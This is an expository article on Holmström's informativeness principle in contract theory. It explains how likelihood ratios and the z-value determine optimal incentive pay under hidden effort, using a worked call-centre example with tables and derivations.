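# Holmström's sufficient statistic principle: how the likelihood-ratio z-value determines incentive pay

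## Hidden effort and the problem a pay contract must solve

Holmström's sufficient statistic principle, also called the informativeness principle, is a result in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how agreements can align people whose interests differ. It applies when an employer cannot see how hard a worker works and must base pay on noisy performance data. Under the principle, a pay contract should use an extra measurement if and only if it carries information about the worker's effort that the existing data lack. Bengt Holmström published the result in 1979, and it was part of the work for which he shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Oliver Hart. *Moral Hazard*, a survey by Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), calls it "perhaps the most important conclusion in the moral hazard literature".

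When the worker chooses between only two levels of effort, all the information in the data that matters for incentives can be summarized by one number per possible observation, called the z-value. The z-value is one minus the ratio of the observation's probability under low effort to its probability under high effort.

Economists call the underlying problem "moral hazard". Nineteenth-century fire insurers reportedly coined the term to distinguish fires caused by careless policyholders from those caused by lightning and short circuits. Economists use it without blame. A worker who slacks off when nobody can tell is doing what suits him best, and economists ask what contract would make hard work suit him better.

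### The parties and the order of events

The principal (she) pays the agent (he) to work. They could be a company and its employee, a client and her lawyer, or a board and its chief executive. "Effort" stands for any choice that benefits the principal but burdens the agent in some way, and Holmström (2016) warns against taking the word literally in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. Here the agent chooses between high effort (H) and low effort (L). For the same pay, high effort gives him c units less utility than low effort. The principal wants high effort.

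The principal first offers a contract, which is a schedule that assigns a payment to each possible set of data. The agent either accepts it or gets utility U elsewhere. If he accepts, he chooses his effort. Effort and luck produce the data, and the principal pays what the schedule specifies. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo solve this sequence backwards. The principal works out which effort the agent would choose under each schedule, then picks the schedule she prefers.

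The model rests on several assumptions. When they sign the contract, the two parties know each other's preferences and agree on the probabilities, so the only secret is the effort that comes later. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, trace incentive problems to conflicting aims and private information, and if either is missing the problem goes away. They also make explicit two things that the model takes for granted: the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so there is no bargaining, and a court enforces the contract. Because a court must enforce it, effort can be hidden in the relevant sense even when the manager sees it. A manager may know that an employee is idling but be unable to prove it, and as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out in *Contract Theory* (2016), a contract cannot depend on effort that no court can verify.

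The principal is risk neutral, meaning that she cares only about what she pays on average. The Academy justifies this assumption by saying that she is often richer or better diversified than the agent. The agent is risk averse, meaning that each extra unit of pay adds less to his utility than the one before. His total utility is u(w), the utility he gets from his pay w, minus the cost of his effort. Holmström concedes that separating pay and effort in this way is restrictive, but it is common practice.

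A small example makes all this concrete. A call-centre worker's month ends in one of four kinds of record, A, B, C or D, which might be combinations of calls handled and complaints received. How likely each record is depends on how hard he worked:

| Record | Probability under high effort, f_H | Probability under low effort, f_L | Ratio f_L/f_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
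| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.35 | 3.5 |

His utility from pay w is u(w) = √w. High effort reduces his utility by c = 1, and another job would give him utility U = 3.

### The principal's problem

The principal looks for the schedule w(x), one payment for each record x, that gets high effort at the lowest average cost:

minimise Σ f_H(x) w(x)

subject to

Σ f_H(x) u(w(x)) − c ≥ Σ f_L(x) u(w(x))  (incentive constraint)

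Σ f_H(x) u(w(x)) − c ≥ U  (participation constraint)

The incentive constraint makes working hard at least as good for the agent as not doing so. The participation constraint makes the job at least as good as his alternative. In his lecture, Holmström sets up the problem slightly differently, with the principal maximising output minus pay, but once she has chosen high effort, her expected output is fixed, so she only has to minimise pay. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo credit this two-step procedure to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who in 1983 proposed finding the cheapest contract for each effort level and then comparing the levels.

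If the principal could observe effort, her contract would only have to satisfy the participation constraint. She would require high effort and pay a fixed wage of 16, which solves √w − 1 = 3. For low effort she would pay a fixed wage of 9, since √9 = 3. She would therefore choose high effort whenever it adds more than 7 to expected output.

With hidden effort the flat wage of 16 fails. A hard-working agent gets 4 − 1 = 3 from it and a slacking agent gets 4, so he slacks. Writing u_A for the utility he gets from the pay that goes with record A, and so on, the incentive constraint becomes

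0.2 u_A + 0.15 u_B − 0.1 u_C − 0.25 u_D ≥ 1.

Pay has to vary with the record to satisfy this. The coefficients add up to zero, so a flat wage, which gives equal utilities, makes the left side zero.

### Why variable pay costs more

A risk-averse agent accepts variable pay only if it is higher on average than the fixed pay he would accept. Suppose a worker's utility is the square root of his pay, and he faces a coin toss between 9 and 25. His average utility is 4, the same as from a certain 16, but the average payment is 17. The extra 1 only compensates him for the risk.

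The same thing happens in a contract that gets him to work. Suppose the principal pays one amount for A or B and a lower amount for C or D. High effort raises the chance of A or B from 0.35 to 0.70, so the gap in utility between the two payments must be at least 1/0.35, or about 2.86, to make high effort worthwhile for him. For his average utility to reach 4 as well, the lower payment must give him utility 2 and the higher one about 4.86. The payments are then 4 and about 23.59, with an average of about 17.71.

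The principal therefore pays 1.71 more than she would if she could watch the agent work, and the agent is no better off, because his utility net of effort is still 3. This excess is the agency cost. It can change whether the principal chooses to induce high effort, which must now add 8.71 to expected output, rather than 7, to be worth paying for under this contract. A cheaper contract exists, because the two-payment contract treats C and D alike even though D is a much stronger sign of slacking, but every contract that satisfies the incentive constraint in this example costs more than 16.

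### Three cases in which hidden effort costs nothing

Holmström's lecture lists three situations in which the principal does as well with hidden effort as she would if she could see everything.

The simplest case has no uncertainty. If output depends only on effort, the principal can infer effort from output. The principal pays the observable-effort wage if output reaches the level that high effort produces and nothing if it falls short, so the agent bears no risk.

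The cost also disappears if the agent is risk-neutral and can bear losses. The principal can in effect rent him the business for a fixed fee and let him keep everything he produces. The agent then weighs the cost of his effort against its full benefit, and he does not mind the risk. In the call-centre example, a worker who valued pay at exactly w would accept 2 for C or D and 4.86 for A or B. Those payments average 4, which is what the principal would pay if effort were visible. Such contracts can be ruled out if the agent lacks the money to pay the fee or if there is a floor under pay.

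Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved that the principal gains nothing from monitoring the agent in either of these situations. They extended the no-uncertainty result to cases where she learns afterwards what luck contributed, since she can then work out his effort from the output. They concluded that there are potential gains from monitoring in every other case.

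That conclusion misses a case, in which low effort can produce outcomes that high effort cannot. In Holmström's example, output equals effort plus a random amount spread evenly between 0 and 1. More effort raises the whole range of possible outputs, so output below the high-effort range proves that the agent slacked. The principal can impose a harsh penalty for output that low and pay a flat wage otherwise, and an agent who works hard knows he will never suffer the penalty. Harris and Raviv had assumed that pay varies smoothly with output, which excludes this contract because its pay drops abruptly at the bottom of the high-effort range.

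The punishment must be harsh enough. Suppose the call centre had a fifth record, E, that a hard-working agent never produces. Paying 16 for the other records and nothing for E would keep him at high effort only if slacking led to E at least a quarter of the time. If the chance were any smaller, the risk of losing the whole wage would not outweigh the effort he saved.

The table above fits none of the three situations, because luck plays a part, the worker is risk averse, and each record can follow either effort level. The principal can never be certain which effort level the worker chose, so the contract has to rely on evidence of varying strength.

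### Likelihood ratios, sufficient statistics and multipliers

The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio, f_L/f_H, which measures that strength. It is the record's probability under low effort divided by its probability under high effort. A record with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way and so is no evidence about effort. Record D, with a ratio of 3.5, is evidence of low effort, and A, with 0.5, is evidence of high effort. (Some authors, including Holmström in his lecture, mostly use the inverse, f_H/f_L.) An outsider who initially thought low and high effort equally probable should put the odds at 3.5 to 1 on low effort after seeing D, and at 2 to 1 on high effort after seeing A.

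Record B leads to the same odds as A, so a report that distinguishes only "A or B", C and D is as useful for judging effort as the full record. Such a report is a sufficient statistic, a summary of data that loses nothing relevant to the unknown in question. If the record is A or B, the chance that it is A is 4/7 whether the agent worked hard (0.40 out of 0.70) or not (0.20 out of 0.35), so which of the two occurs depends only on luck.

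A summary x is sufficient for effort e when the joint probability of x and any further detail y factors into g(x|e) h(y|x), where only g depends on e. For example, the average of independent measurements from a normal distribution with known variance is sufficient for the unknown mean, so someone estimating the mean doesn't need the individual measurements.

Applying statistics here is odd because the principal designed the contract so that the agent would work hard, and she knows that he did. Holmström notes in the lecture that she has nothing left to infer when the record arrives. The likelihood ratios matter because the principal must set the pay schedule before the agent chooses, and they measure how much a payment attached to each record rewards one choice over the other.

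The remaining tool is the Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for optimising under constraints. Each constraint has a multiplier, which measures how much the best achievable result worsens when the constraint tightens slightly. For example, when effort is visible, raising the worker's outside utility from 3 to 3.1 tightens the participation constraint and raises the wage from 16 to 16.81, or about 8 units of pay per unit of utility. The multiplier is 8, the rate for very small increases in outside utility. A constraint that does not restrict the principal has a multiplier of zero.

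In the hidden-effort problem, λ conventionally denotes the multiplier on the participation constraint and μ the multiplier on the incentive constraint. Holmström shows that both are positive. If μ were zero, the best contract would be a flat wage, and the agent would slack. If λ were zero, the agent would be getting more than he needs to stay, so the principal could save money by cutting his utility by the same amount after every record, which would leave his incentives unchanged.

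### Where the model came from

Holmström became interested in incentives while working as a young mathematician at Ahlstrom, a Finnish industrial conglomerate. He collected data from its factories for a large planning model. People at the factories knew the data would decide each factory's share of investment funds, and they were slow to provide it. He came to distrust the data and advised dropping the project.

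Robert Wilson, Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser, and Stephen Ross did early work on hidden effort between 1969 and 1973. By the Academy's account, they mainly studied special cases in which the principal could do as well as if effort were visible. They usually treated output as the joint product of effort and a random state of the world. To find the best contract, they took derivatives of the pay schedule, but the best schedule may not have derivatives, as the sliding box example shows.

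James Mirrlees, who won the Nobel prize in 1996, avoided this problem by dropping the random state. In his formulation the agent chooses a probability distribution over outcomes, and effort is a label for the distribution he picks. The call-centre table has this form, since it lists two distributions and leaves out busy phone lines and angry customers. In *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, finished in 1975 and published in 1999, Mirrlees also showed that threats of extreme punishment can sometimes bring the principal arbitrarily close to the visible-effort outcome. He warned that when effort is continuous, replacing the agent's choice with the condition that no small change in effort would make him better off can give the wrong answer. This problem does not arise with two effort levels, because the agent's choice then reduces to a single inequality.

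Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) used Mirrlees's formulation to ask when additional, imperfect information can improve on a contract that depends on output alone. Harris and Raviv had already given a partial answer, for monitoring that catches any shirking with some positive probability. Holmström objected that such monitoring is nearly equivalent to observing effort directly. Under his own condition, which does not require such monitoring, additional information has value exactly when output is not a sufficient statistic for output and the new information together.

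Shavell (1979) independently proved part of the same result in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, published in the same issue of the *Bell Journal of Economics* as Holmström's article. Shavell proved that informative signals are worth using. Holmström also proved the converse, that a signal is not worth including in the contract if it adds no information about effort.

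## Reducing performance data to the z-value

When the agent chooses between two effort levels, a few lines of algebra reduce the incentive constraint to a condition on one feature of the data. The constraint requires the agent's expected utility from pay to be at least c higher if he works hard than if he does not:

Σ f_H(x) u(w(x)) − Σ f_L(x) u(w(x)) ≥ c

Both sums run over the same records, so they combine into one:

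Σ [f_H(x) − f_L(x)] u(w(x)) ≥ c

The bracket is the amount by which hard work raises or lowers the probability of record x. Taking f_H(x) outside the bracket gives

Σ f_H(x) [1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)] u(w(x)) ≥ c

The new bracket is the z-value of record x, or z(x). The sum now weights each record by its probability under high effort, which makes it an average computed as if the agent works hard. With E_H as the symbol for such averages, the constraint becomes

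E_H[u(w)·z] ≥ c

For continuous data, such as sales or response times, the same steps work with integrals and densities in place of sums and probabilities.

Expected pay and the participation constraint also use the high-effort probabilities, so every average in the problem now has the same weights. The low-effort probabilities enter only through z.

The name "z-value" comes from Li and Yang (2020), *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology*. It is unrelated to the z-score of statistics, which measures how many standard deviations an observation lies from the mean. The expression appeared earlier, without a name, in the wage formula of Hart and Holmström (1987), *The theory of contracts*.

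For the call-centre worker the z-values are as follows:

| Record | f_H | f_L | z = 1 − f_L/f_H | f_H × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.35 | −2.5 | −0.25 |

The last column contains the coefficients of the worker's incentive constraint from the previous section, 0.2 u_A + 0.15 u_B − 0.1 u_C − 0.25 u_D ≥ 1.

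A z-value can be read as the change in the advantage of working hard per unit of expected utility that the hard-working agent receives. Suppose the principal raises the utility attached to record D by one unit. A hard-working agent produces D with probability 0.10, so his expected utility rises by 0.10. A slacking agent produces it with probability 0.35, so his rises by 0.35. The advantage of working hard therefore shrinks by 0.25, or 2.5 per unit of the hard-working agent's expected utility. Adding a unit at record A instead widens the advantage by 0.5 per unit of his expected utility. In his 1979 article, Holmström similarly interpreted the counterpart of z for continuous effort as a benefit-cost ratio for departing from the best sharing of risk.

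Li and Yang also define the z-value of a group of data points, as the average of z over the group under high effort. This equals one minus the ratio of the group's total probability under low effort to its total probability under high effort. C and D together have probability 0.30 under high effort and 0.65 under low effort, so the z-value of "C or D" is 1 − 0.65/0.30, or about −1.17. The two-payment contract of the previous section, which gave utility 4.86 for A or B and 2 for C or D, also satisfies the constraint written this way, since 0.7 × 0.5 × 4.86 − 0.3 × 1.17 × 2 equals 1 up to rounding.

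### The range of z

Under high effort z averages zero, because

E_H[z] = Σ f_H(x) − Σ f_L(x) = 1 − 1 = 0

Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so if hard work makes some records more likely, it must make others less likely. Because z averages zero, E_H[u(w)·z] is the covariance between utility and z, which measures how much the two move together. The principal can therefore get high effort only if the contract makes this covariance at least c. A flat wage makes it zero, so it cannot induce high effort when c is positive.

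No z-value can exceed 1, because a ratio of probabilities is never negative. A record that is a hundred times more likely under high effort than under low effort has a z-value of 0.99, and one that is impossible under low effort has a z-value of 1.

In the other direction z may have no limit. A record that is a hundred times likelier under low effort has a z-value of −99. Suppose that output varies according to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, around an average of 1 if the agent works hard and 0 if he does not. The likelihood ratio at output x is then e^(0.5 − x), so that

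z(x) = 1 − e^(0.5 − x)

An output of 3 has a z-value of 0.92, and an output of 10 has a z-value just below 1. An output of −2 has a z-value of about −11, and an output of −4 about −89. Outputs that low are very rare when the agent works hard, so the z-value can still average zero. Li and Yang's article gives the range of z as (−∞, −1), but this must be a misprint for (−∞, 1), since values below −1 cannot average zero.

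Dividing by f_H(x) is possible only if a hard-working agent can produce record x. Record E in the previous section, which only a slacking agent produces, has no z-value. Holmström's *Lecture Slides* (2016), from a course at MIT, require the two distributions to cover the same outcomes, since otherwise some outcomes would reveal the agent's effort with certainty. Li and Yang likewise assume that every data point has positive density under both effort levels.

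### Why pay need depend only on z

A pay scheme may satisfy both constraints but sometimes pay different amounts for records with the same z-value. The principal can always replace it, at no extra cost, with one that still satisfies both constraints and whose pay depends only on the z-value.

She sorts the records into groups, one for each value of z. Within each group she works out the average utility that the old scheme gives a hard-working agent. The new scheme pays, for every record in the group, the fixed amount that yields this utility. If v(x) = u(w(x)) is the utility from the old scheme at record x, the new utility is

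v̄(z) = E_H[v | z]

where the bar after v means that the average covers only records with that value of z.

The participation constraint still holds, because replacing numbers by their group averages leaves the overall average unchanged:

E_H[v̄] = E_H[v]

The incentive constraint still holds as well. Within a group z is a constant that multiplies every utility, so averaging the utilities first and multiplying afterwards gives the same result as multiplying first:

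E_H[v̄·z] = E_H[v·z]

Expected pay falls or stays the same. Within each group the agent used to face a gamble over different payments and now gets a certain payment with the same average utility. Because he is risk averse, the certain payment is smaller than the average payment it replaces, just as a certain 16 was worth as much to him as the coin toss that cost 17 on average. In symbols, with u⁻¹ for the pay that yields a given utility,

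u⁻¹(v̄(z)) ≤ E_H[w | z]

which is a case of Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal only if the old scheme already paid the same amount throughout the group. Any scheme that pays differently for equal z-values therefore costs more than it needs to.

The proof depends on averaging utility rather than pay. In Holmström's slides, the principal chooses the utility at each record, which then determines the pay. Both constraints are therefore linear in her choices, so they still hold after averaging.

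Suppose the call centre pays 25 for A, 16 for B, 12.25 for C and 1 for D, which gives the worker utilities of 5, 4, 3.5 and 1. If he works hard, his expected utility from pay is 4, or 3 after the cost of effort. If he slacks, it is 3. Both constraints hold exactly, and the average wage bill is 17.35.

Records A and B share a z-value of 0.5, and a hard-working agent produces A four times for every three times he produces B. His average utility over the two is (4 × 5 + 3 × 4)/7, or about 4.57, and a payment of about 20.90 gives him the same utility. If the principal pays 20.90 for either record, the agent still expects a utility of 4 from working hard and 3 from slacking, and the average wage bill drops to 17.18. Record A might stand for a month of many calls and a few complaints, and B for a month of fewer calls and no complaints. The principal may strongly prefer one to the other, but they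 are equally good evidence of effort, so she saves money by paying the same for both.

Holmström used the same averaging step in 1979 to prove half of his theorem on extra signals, that a signal has no value if it adds no information about effort. He held output fixed and averaged utility over the extra signal. He commented that "pure randomization does not pay". Once z is known, the remaining detail in a record gives no further information about effort, so paying according to it amounts to entering the agent in a lottery.

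Li and Yang reach the principle differently, by solving an example with square-root utility and no pay below zero. They find that the minimum cost of incentives depends on the performance data only through the z-values and their probabilities. The averaging argument holds for any risk-averse utility function. It also holds when pay has a floor or a cap, because the payment that yields the average utility lies between the lowest and highest payments of the old scheme.

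### z as a sufficient statistic

The definition of z can be turned round to give

f_L(x) = f_H(x) × (1 − z(x))

The probability of a record is therefore f_H(x) times a factor that is 1 under high effort and 1 − z(x) under low effort. Only this factor depends on effort, and it depends on the record only through z, so z is a sufficient statistic for effort by the factorisation criterion. Slacking multiplies the probability of every record in a group by the same number, so the proportions within the group do not change. This is why A and B occur in the ratio of four to three whatever the worker does, and why the averaging step also leaves the slacking agent's utility unchanged.

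The full record is also a sufficient statistic, but it contains redundant detail. A sufficient statistic is minimal if every other sufficient statistic determines it, so that it has no such redundancy. Lecture notes from Imperial College London give a test that Lehmann and Scheffé published in 1950. A statistic is minimal if it takes equal values at two data points exactly when the ratio of their probabilities does not depend on the unknown parameter. Here the parameter is effort, so the test compares f_H(x)/f_H(y) with f_L(x)/f_L(y). These ratios are equal exactly when f_L(x)/f_H(x) = f_L(y)/f_H(y), and hence when z(x) = z(y). The z-value is therefore minimal, and any coarser summary would lose information about effort.

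A single number is enough because there are only two effort levels. According to statistics notes from Simon Fraser University, a minimal sufficient statistic is in general a function that gives, for each parameter value, the log-probability of the data minus the log-probability at a fixed reference value. Here the parameter is effort, so if high effort is the reference, only the value at low effort remains, and it equals ln(1 − z). With a third effort level there would be two such numbers, one for each alternative to the effort the principal wants.

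An observer's beliefs about effort contain the same information as z. Suppose someone initially assigns probability p to high effort and revises this to q after seeing the record. Hart and Holmström rewrite the likelihood ratio with Bayes's rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, and the result in terms of z is

z = (q − p) / (q(1 − p))

If an observer initially assigns probability one half to high effort, record A raises that probability to 2/3, C lowers it to 2/5, and D lowers it to 2/9. The formula converts these beliefs to z-values of 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. Two records that leave the observer with the same belief have the same z, so they must earn the same pay. The belief q, the likelihood ratio or its logarithm would also summarize the record, but z has the advantage that the incentive constraint is linear in it.

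The reduction is greater when there is more data. Suppose the call centre judges the worker on two months, that he chooses one effort level for both, and that luck in one month is independent of luck in the other. The likelihood ratio of a pair of monthly records is the product of the monthly ratios, which are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The sixteen possible pairs therefore have only six z-values, which are 0.75, 0.25, −0.75, −1.25, −4.25 and −11.25. A pair made up of C and either A or B, in any order, has a ratio of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and a z-value of 0.25. Averaging the monthly z-values of 0.5 and −0.5 would wrongly give zero, because the ratios of independent pieces of evidence must be multiplied.

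Li and Yang consider much richer data. In their leading example, a data point is a digital encoding of a call's main characteristics, such as the customer's mood and the quality of the agent's voice. The contract requires only one number from this encoding, however long it is.

Amershi and Hughes (1989), in *Multiple Signals, Statistical Sufficiency, and Pareto Orderings of Best Agency Contracts*, asked when sufficient statistics are strictly better for contracting than every summary that is not sufficient. They found that the best pay scheme must then itself be a sufficient statistic, which is possible only if a one-dimensional sufficient statistic exists. They therefore called strict superiority the exceptional case. With two effort levels, z is always a one-dimensional sufficient statistic, but pay must still vary enough with z that z can be recovered from it.

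### What the proof assumes

The most visible restriction is that the agent has only two effort levels. If he could choose a third, he might be tempted by either alternative, and one z-value might not capture both temptations. With only two levels, though, the principal does not need the first-order approach, the shortcut for continuous effort whose pitfalls Mirrlees pointed out. Azevedo and Wolff (2025) call the known conditions for its validity restrictive, but they show that the approach is broadly valid when pay has a floor and the agent's outside utility is high enough.

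The proof also assumes that the agent's utility is separable in pay and effort. The averaging step replaces a gamble with a certain payment that a hard-working agent values equally. With separable utility, a slacking agent also values the two equally. If slacking made him more averse to risk, he would prefer the certain payment when slacking, so removing the gamble would make slacking more attractive. Deliberately randomising pay could then help the principal. Hart and Holmström credit Frøystein Gjesdal with showing in 1982 that the case against randomisation depends on separability.

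The proof does not require additive separability. Its averaging step also works if effort costs the agent money and his utility is exponential, −e^(−r(w − cost)), where r measures his aversion to risk. Effort then only multiplies the utility of pay by a constant, so his attitude to a gamble over pay is the same whether he works or slacks.

Because the principal is risk neutral, she does not care which records she pays more for. Holmström's slides note that the performance measure therefore doesn't have to be her profit, since it matters only as a signal of effort. If she were risk averse, she would want the agent to share the risk in her profits. If A were a profitable month for the call centre and B a poor one, she would pay more after A, even though the two records are equally good evidence of effort. Pay would then depend on profit as well as on z.

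The contract must also be enforceable, and the principal must keep to it even when both parties would prefer to change it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this second requirement full commitment. Both parties may want a change after the agent has finished his work but before the record comes in. Under the scheme that costs 17.18 on average, a hard-working agent values his uncertain pay the same as a guaranteed 16, so both would gain if the principal offered him a fixed 16.50 instead. But an agent who expected such an offer would treat the job as paying a flat wage and would slack from the start.

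The assumption that courts will enforce the contract is also stronger than it looks. Hart and Holmström object that it treats some terms as costless to enforce and others as impossible to enforce, and that it predicts contracts far more complicated than real ones. One answer is that much of the contract can remain unwritten. Holmström observed in 1979 that employment contracts inside firms rarely mention monitoring information, though firms use it, and argued that firms honour the unwritten understanding to protect their reputation in the labour market.

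Finally, to calculate any z-value, the principal has to know f_L, the probabilities that would apply if the agent slacked. She cannot observe these probabilities under an effective contract, because all the performance data come from an agent who worked hard.

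## From the z-value to the wage

Records with the same z-value should earn the same pay, but how much should each z-value earn? The answer comes from the Lagrangian, which combines the wage bill with the two constraints, each weighted by its multiplier:

Σ f_H(x) w(x) − λ[Σ f_H(x) u(w(x)) − c − U] − μ[Σ f_H(x) z(x) u(w(x)) − c]

Suppose the principal raises the pay for one record x by a very small amount. For each unit of extra pay, her expected wage bill rises by f_H(x), the chance that she has to pay it. The agent's expected utility rises by f_H(x) u′(w), where u′(w) is his marginal utility, the utility he gets from one more unit of pay. The extra utility loosens the participation constraint, which is worth λ per unit to her. It also changes the advantage of working hard by z(x) times as much, and that is worth μ per unit. If the gain differed from the cost she could save money by adjusting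 the payment, so at the best schedule

f_H(x) = λ f_H(x) u′(w) + μ f_H(x) z(x) u′(w)

Dividing by f_H(x) u′(w) gives the wage rule:

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ z(x)

Hart and Holmström derive the rule in this form and trace it to Mirrlees. The left side is the money needed to give the agent one more unit of utility. It rises with pay because he is risk averse, so he is paid more for a record with a higher z-value. The probability f_H(x) has cancelled out, so he is paid the same for a rare record as for a common one if their z-values are equal.

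Any pay schedule that follows the rule with nonnegative multipliers and meets both constraints exactly is the cheapest one. This is because the problem becomes a standard convex one when the principal chooses utilities instead of payments, as Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) explains, following Grossman and Hart.

### What the multipliers measure

Since z averages zero under high effort, averaging both sides of the rule gives

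λ = E_H[1/u′(w)]

So λ is the average cost of giving the agent one more small unit of utility whatever the record, which the principal would have to do if the agent's outside offer improved by that much. It is positive because every term in the average is positive.

The other multiplier, μ, is the cost of widening the gap in expected utility between working and slacking by one small unit. Stole gives a neat proof, due to Ian Jewitt, that it is positive. Multiply both sides of the rule by u(w) and average again. Using E_H[u(w)·z] = c and the formula for λ, the result is

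μc = Cov_H(u(w), 1/u′(w))

where Cov_H is the covariance under high effort. Utility and the cost of extra utility both rise with pay, so they move together whenever pay varies, and pay has to vary for the agent to work. Hence μ is positive.

### Logarithmic and exponential utility

How pay varies with z depends on the agent's utility function. If u(w) = ln w, then 1/u′(w) is simply w, and

w = λ + μz

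Pay is linear in z, and λ is the average wage. Suppose that μ is a fifth of λ in the call centre example. The worker then gets 10% more than the average wage for A or B, 10% less for C, and 50% less for D. These differences are enough to motivate him if he dislikes the effort as much as losing about a fifth of his pay.

An agent has constant absolute risk aversion if his attitude to a gamble over a given sum does not depend on how much money he already has. His utility is then u(w) = −e^(−rw), where r measures his aversion to risk, and the rule becomes

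w = (1/r) ln(r(λ + μz))

Pay now rises with z at a diminishing rate. If μ is again a fifth of λ and r = 0.1, the worker gets 0.95 more for A or B than for neutral evidence (z = 0), 1.05 less for C and 6.93 less for D. If effort costs the worker money rather than utility, the rule keeps this form but with a different constant in place of λ.

Every version of the rule limits rewards more tightly than punishments. Because z never exceeds 1, pay never rises above the level at which 1/u′(w) = λ + μ, however good the evidence. There is no matching lower limit on z, and if λ + μz turns negative, no payment satisfies the rule and the contract has to set pay at a floor instead.

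### The call-centre wages

With square-root utility, 1/u′(w) = 2√w, and the rule makes utility linear in z:

√w = λ/2 + (μ/2) z

This case has a complete solution. The participation constraint fixes average utility at U + c, so λ/2 = U + c. Putting the rule into the incentive constraint gives (μ/2) E_H[z²] = c. Since z averages zero, E_H[z²] is its variance, Var_H(z), and therefore

√w = U + c + c z / Var_H(z)

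For the call centre, the variance of z is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 6.25 = 0.85. With U = 3 and c = 1, utility from the wage is 4 + z/0.85.

| Record | z | Utility from pay | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.5 | 4.59 | 21.05 |
| C | −0.5 | 3.41 | 11.64 |
| D | −2.5 | 1.06 | 1.12 |

A hard-working agent's expected utility from pay is 0.7 × 4.588 + 0.2 × 3.412 + 0.1 × 1.059 = 4, which leaves him 3 after the cost of effort, as much as he could get elsewhere. If he slacks, he also gets 0.35 × 4.588 + 0.3 × 3.412 + 0.35 × 1.059 = 3, so both constraints hold exactly.

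The average wage is 17.176, against 17.71 for the two-payment contract. The scheme that paid 20.90, 12.25 and 1 cost 17.179, a fraction of a percent more than the best contract. In this example, a principal who gets the order and rough size of the payments right loses almost nothing compared with following the rule exactly.

The multipliers are λ = 8 and μ = 2/0.85, or about 2.35. The multiplier μ is the rate at which the average wage rises as the required gap in utility widens, with average utility held at 4. If the gap had to be 1.1 instead of 1, the average wage would rise by about 0.25, close to 2.35 × 0.1 = 0.235.

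In this example, a neutral record would earn exactly 16, the wage the principal would pay if she could see effort. Holmström warns that the two wages are not equal in general, a point he credits to Jörgen Weibull. In the logarithmic example above, a neutral record earns about 2.4% more than the agent would earn if effort were visible, because all his pay has to be higher to compensate him for the risk.

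### Why pay follows evidence about a known choice

The principal knows that the worker worked hard, and one hard-working month in ten ends in record D through bad luck. Yet after D she pays him 1.12 instead of 21.05, as if she had concluded that he probably slacked. Holmström calls it "quite surprising" that the best contract should look like statistical inference.

Hart and Holmström's formula for z in terms of an observer's beliefs makes the resemblance exact. With p and q again as the probabilities of high effort before and after seeing the record, the rule becomes

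1/u′(w) = λ + μ (q − p)/(q(1 − p))

The wage is higher than it would be for neutral evidence when a record raises the observer's belief in high effort, and lower when it reduces that belief. The observer's starting belief does not affect the wage. After record D, an observer who starts at one half ends at 2/9 and one who starts at 0.9 ends at 0.72, but both changes convert to a z-value of −2.5 and a wage of 1.12. The principal's own starting belief does not work, because she is already certain of high effort. No record changes her mind, so the fraction for the z-value becomes zero divided by zero.

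The wage resembles an inference about what the agent did because the incentive constraint makes the principal compare the same two probabilities that a statistician would compare to guess the agent's action. Holmström admitted in a footnote to his 1979 article that this interpretation was "not quite accurate", but he thought it matched how people reason about penalties and bonuses in practice.

The puzzle matters most when the principal can offer new terms after the agent has finished his work, because an agent who expects such an offer will slack. Stole reports that Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied this case in 1990 and found that no contract can make the agent choose high effort for certain. At best he chooses it with some probability, and the principal is then truly unsure what he did.

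New terms help the principal, however, if she sees the agent's effort herself but cannot prove it in court, as Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed in 1991. In the call centre, a worker values his contract as much as a guaranteed 16 if he has worked hard and a guaranteed 9 if he has slacked. The principal sees which he did and offers him that amount in exchange for the contract. Working still leaves him as well off as slacking, and high effort now costs her 16, as it would if a court could see it too.

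### When higher output earns less

The rule ties pay to z, so when output is the only performance measure, pay rises with output only if z does. This means that higher output must always be stronger evidence of high effort. Paul Milgrom brought this condition, called the monotone likelihood ratio property, into economics from statistics in 1981. The normal distribution has this property. In the previous section's example, z(x) = 1 − e^(0.5 − x), which always rises with output.

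It is not enough that hard work makes high output more likely. In an example of Stole's with three output levels, high effort raises the chance of exceeding the low level from 0.5 to 0.6 and the chance of exceeding the medium level from 0.1 to 0.5. With the call-centre worker's preferences, the best wages are as follows:

| Output | f_H | f_L | z | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 14.43 |
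| Medium | 0.1 | 0.4 | −3 | 2.53 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 21.55 |

The principal pays by far the least for medium output because it is four times as likely when the agent slacks as when he works hard. Low output is almost as likely when he works hard as when he slacks, so it is weak evidence about effort, and the principal pays nearly the neutral wage for it.

In Holmström's example, output has a two-humped distribution, with one hump for bad times and one for good times. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, a slacking agent produces 0 on average in bad times and 4 in good times, hard work adds 1, and other luck adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. An output of 2 then has a z-value of 0.56 and an output of 4 has a z-value of −0.62, so under the rule the agent earns more for producing 2 than for producing 4. An output of 2 most likely came from a hard-working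 agent in bad times, while an output of 4 almost certainly came in good times, when hard work would have produced 5 on average and slacking 4.

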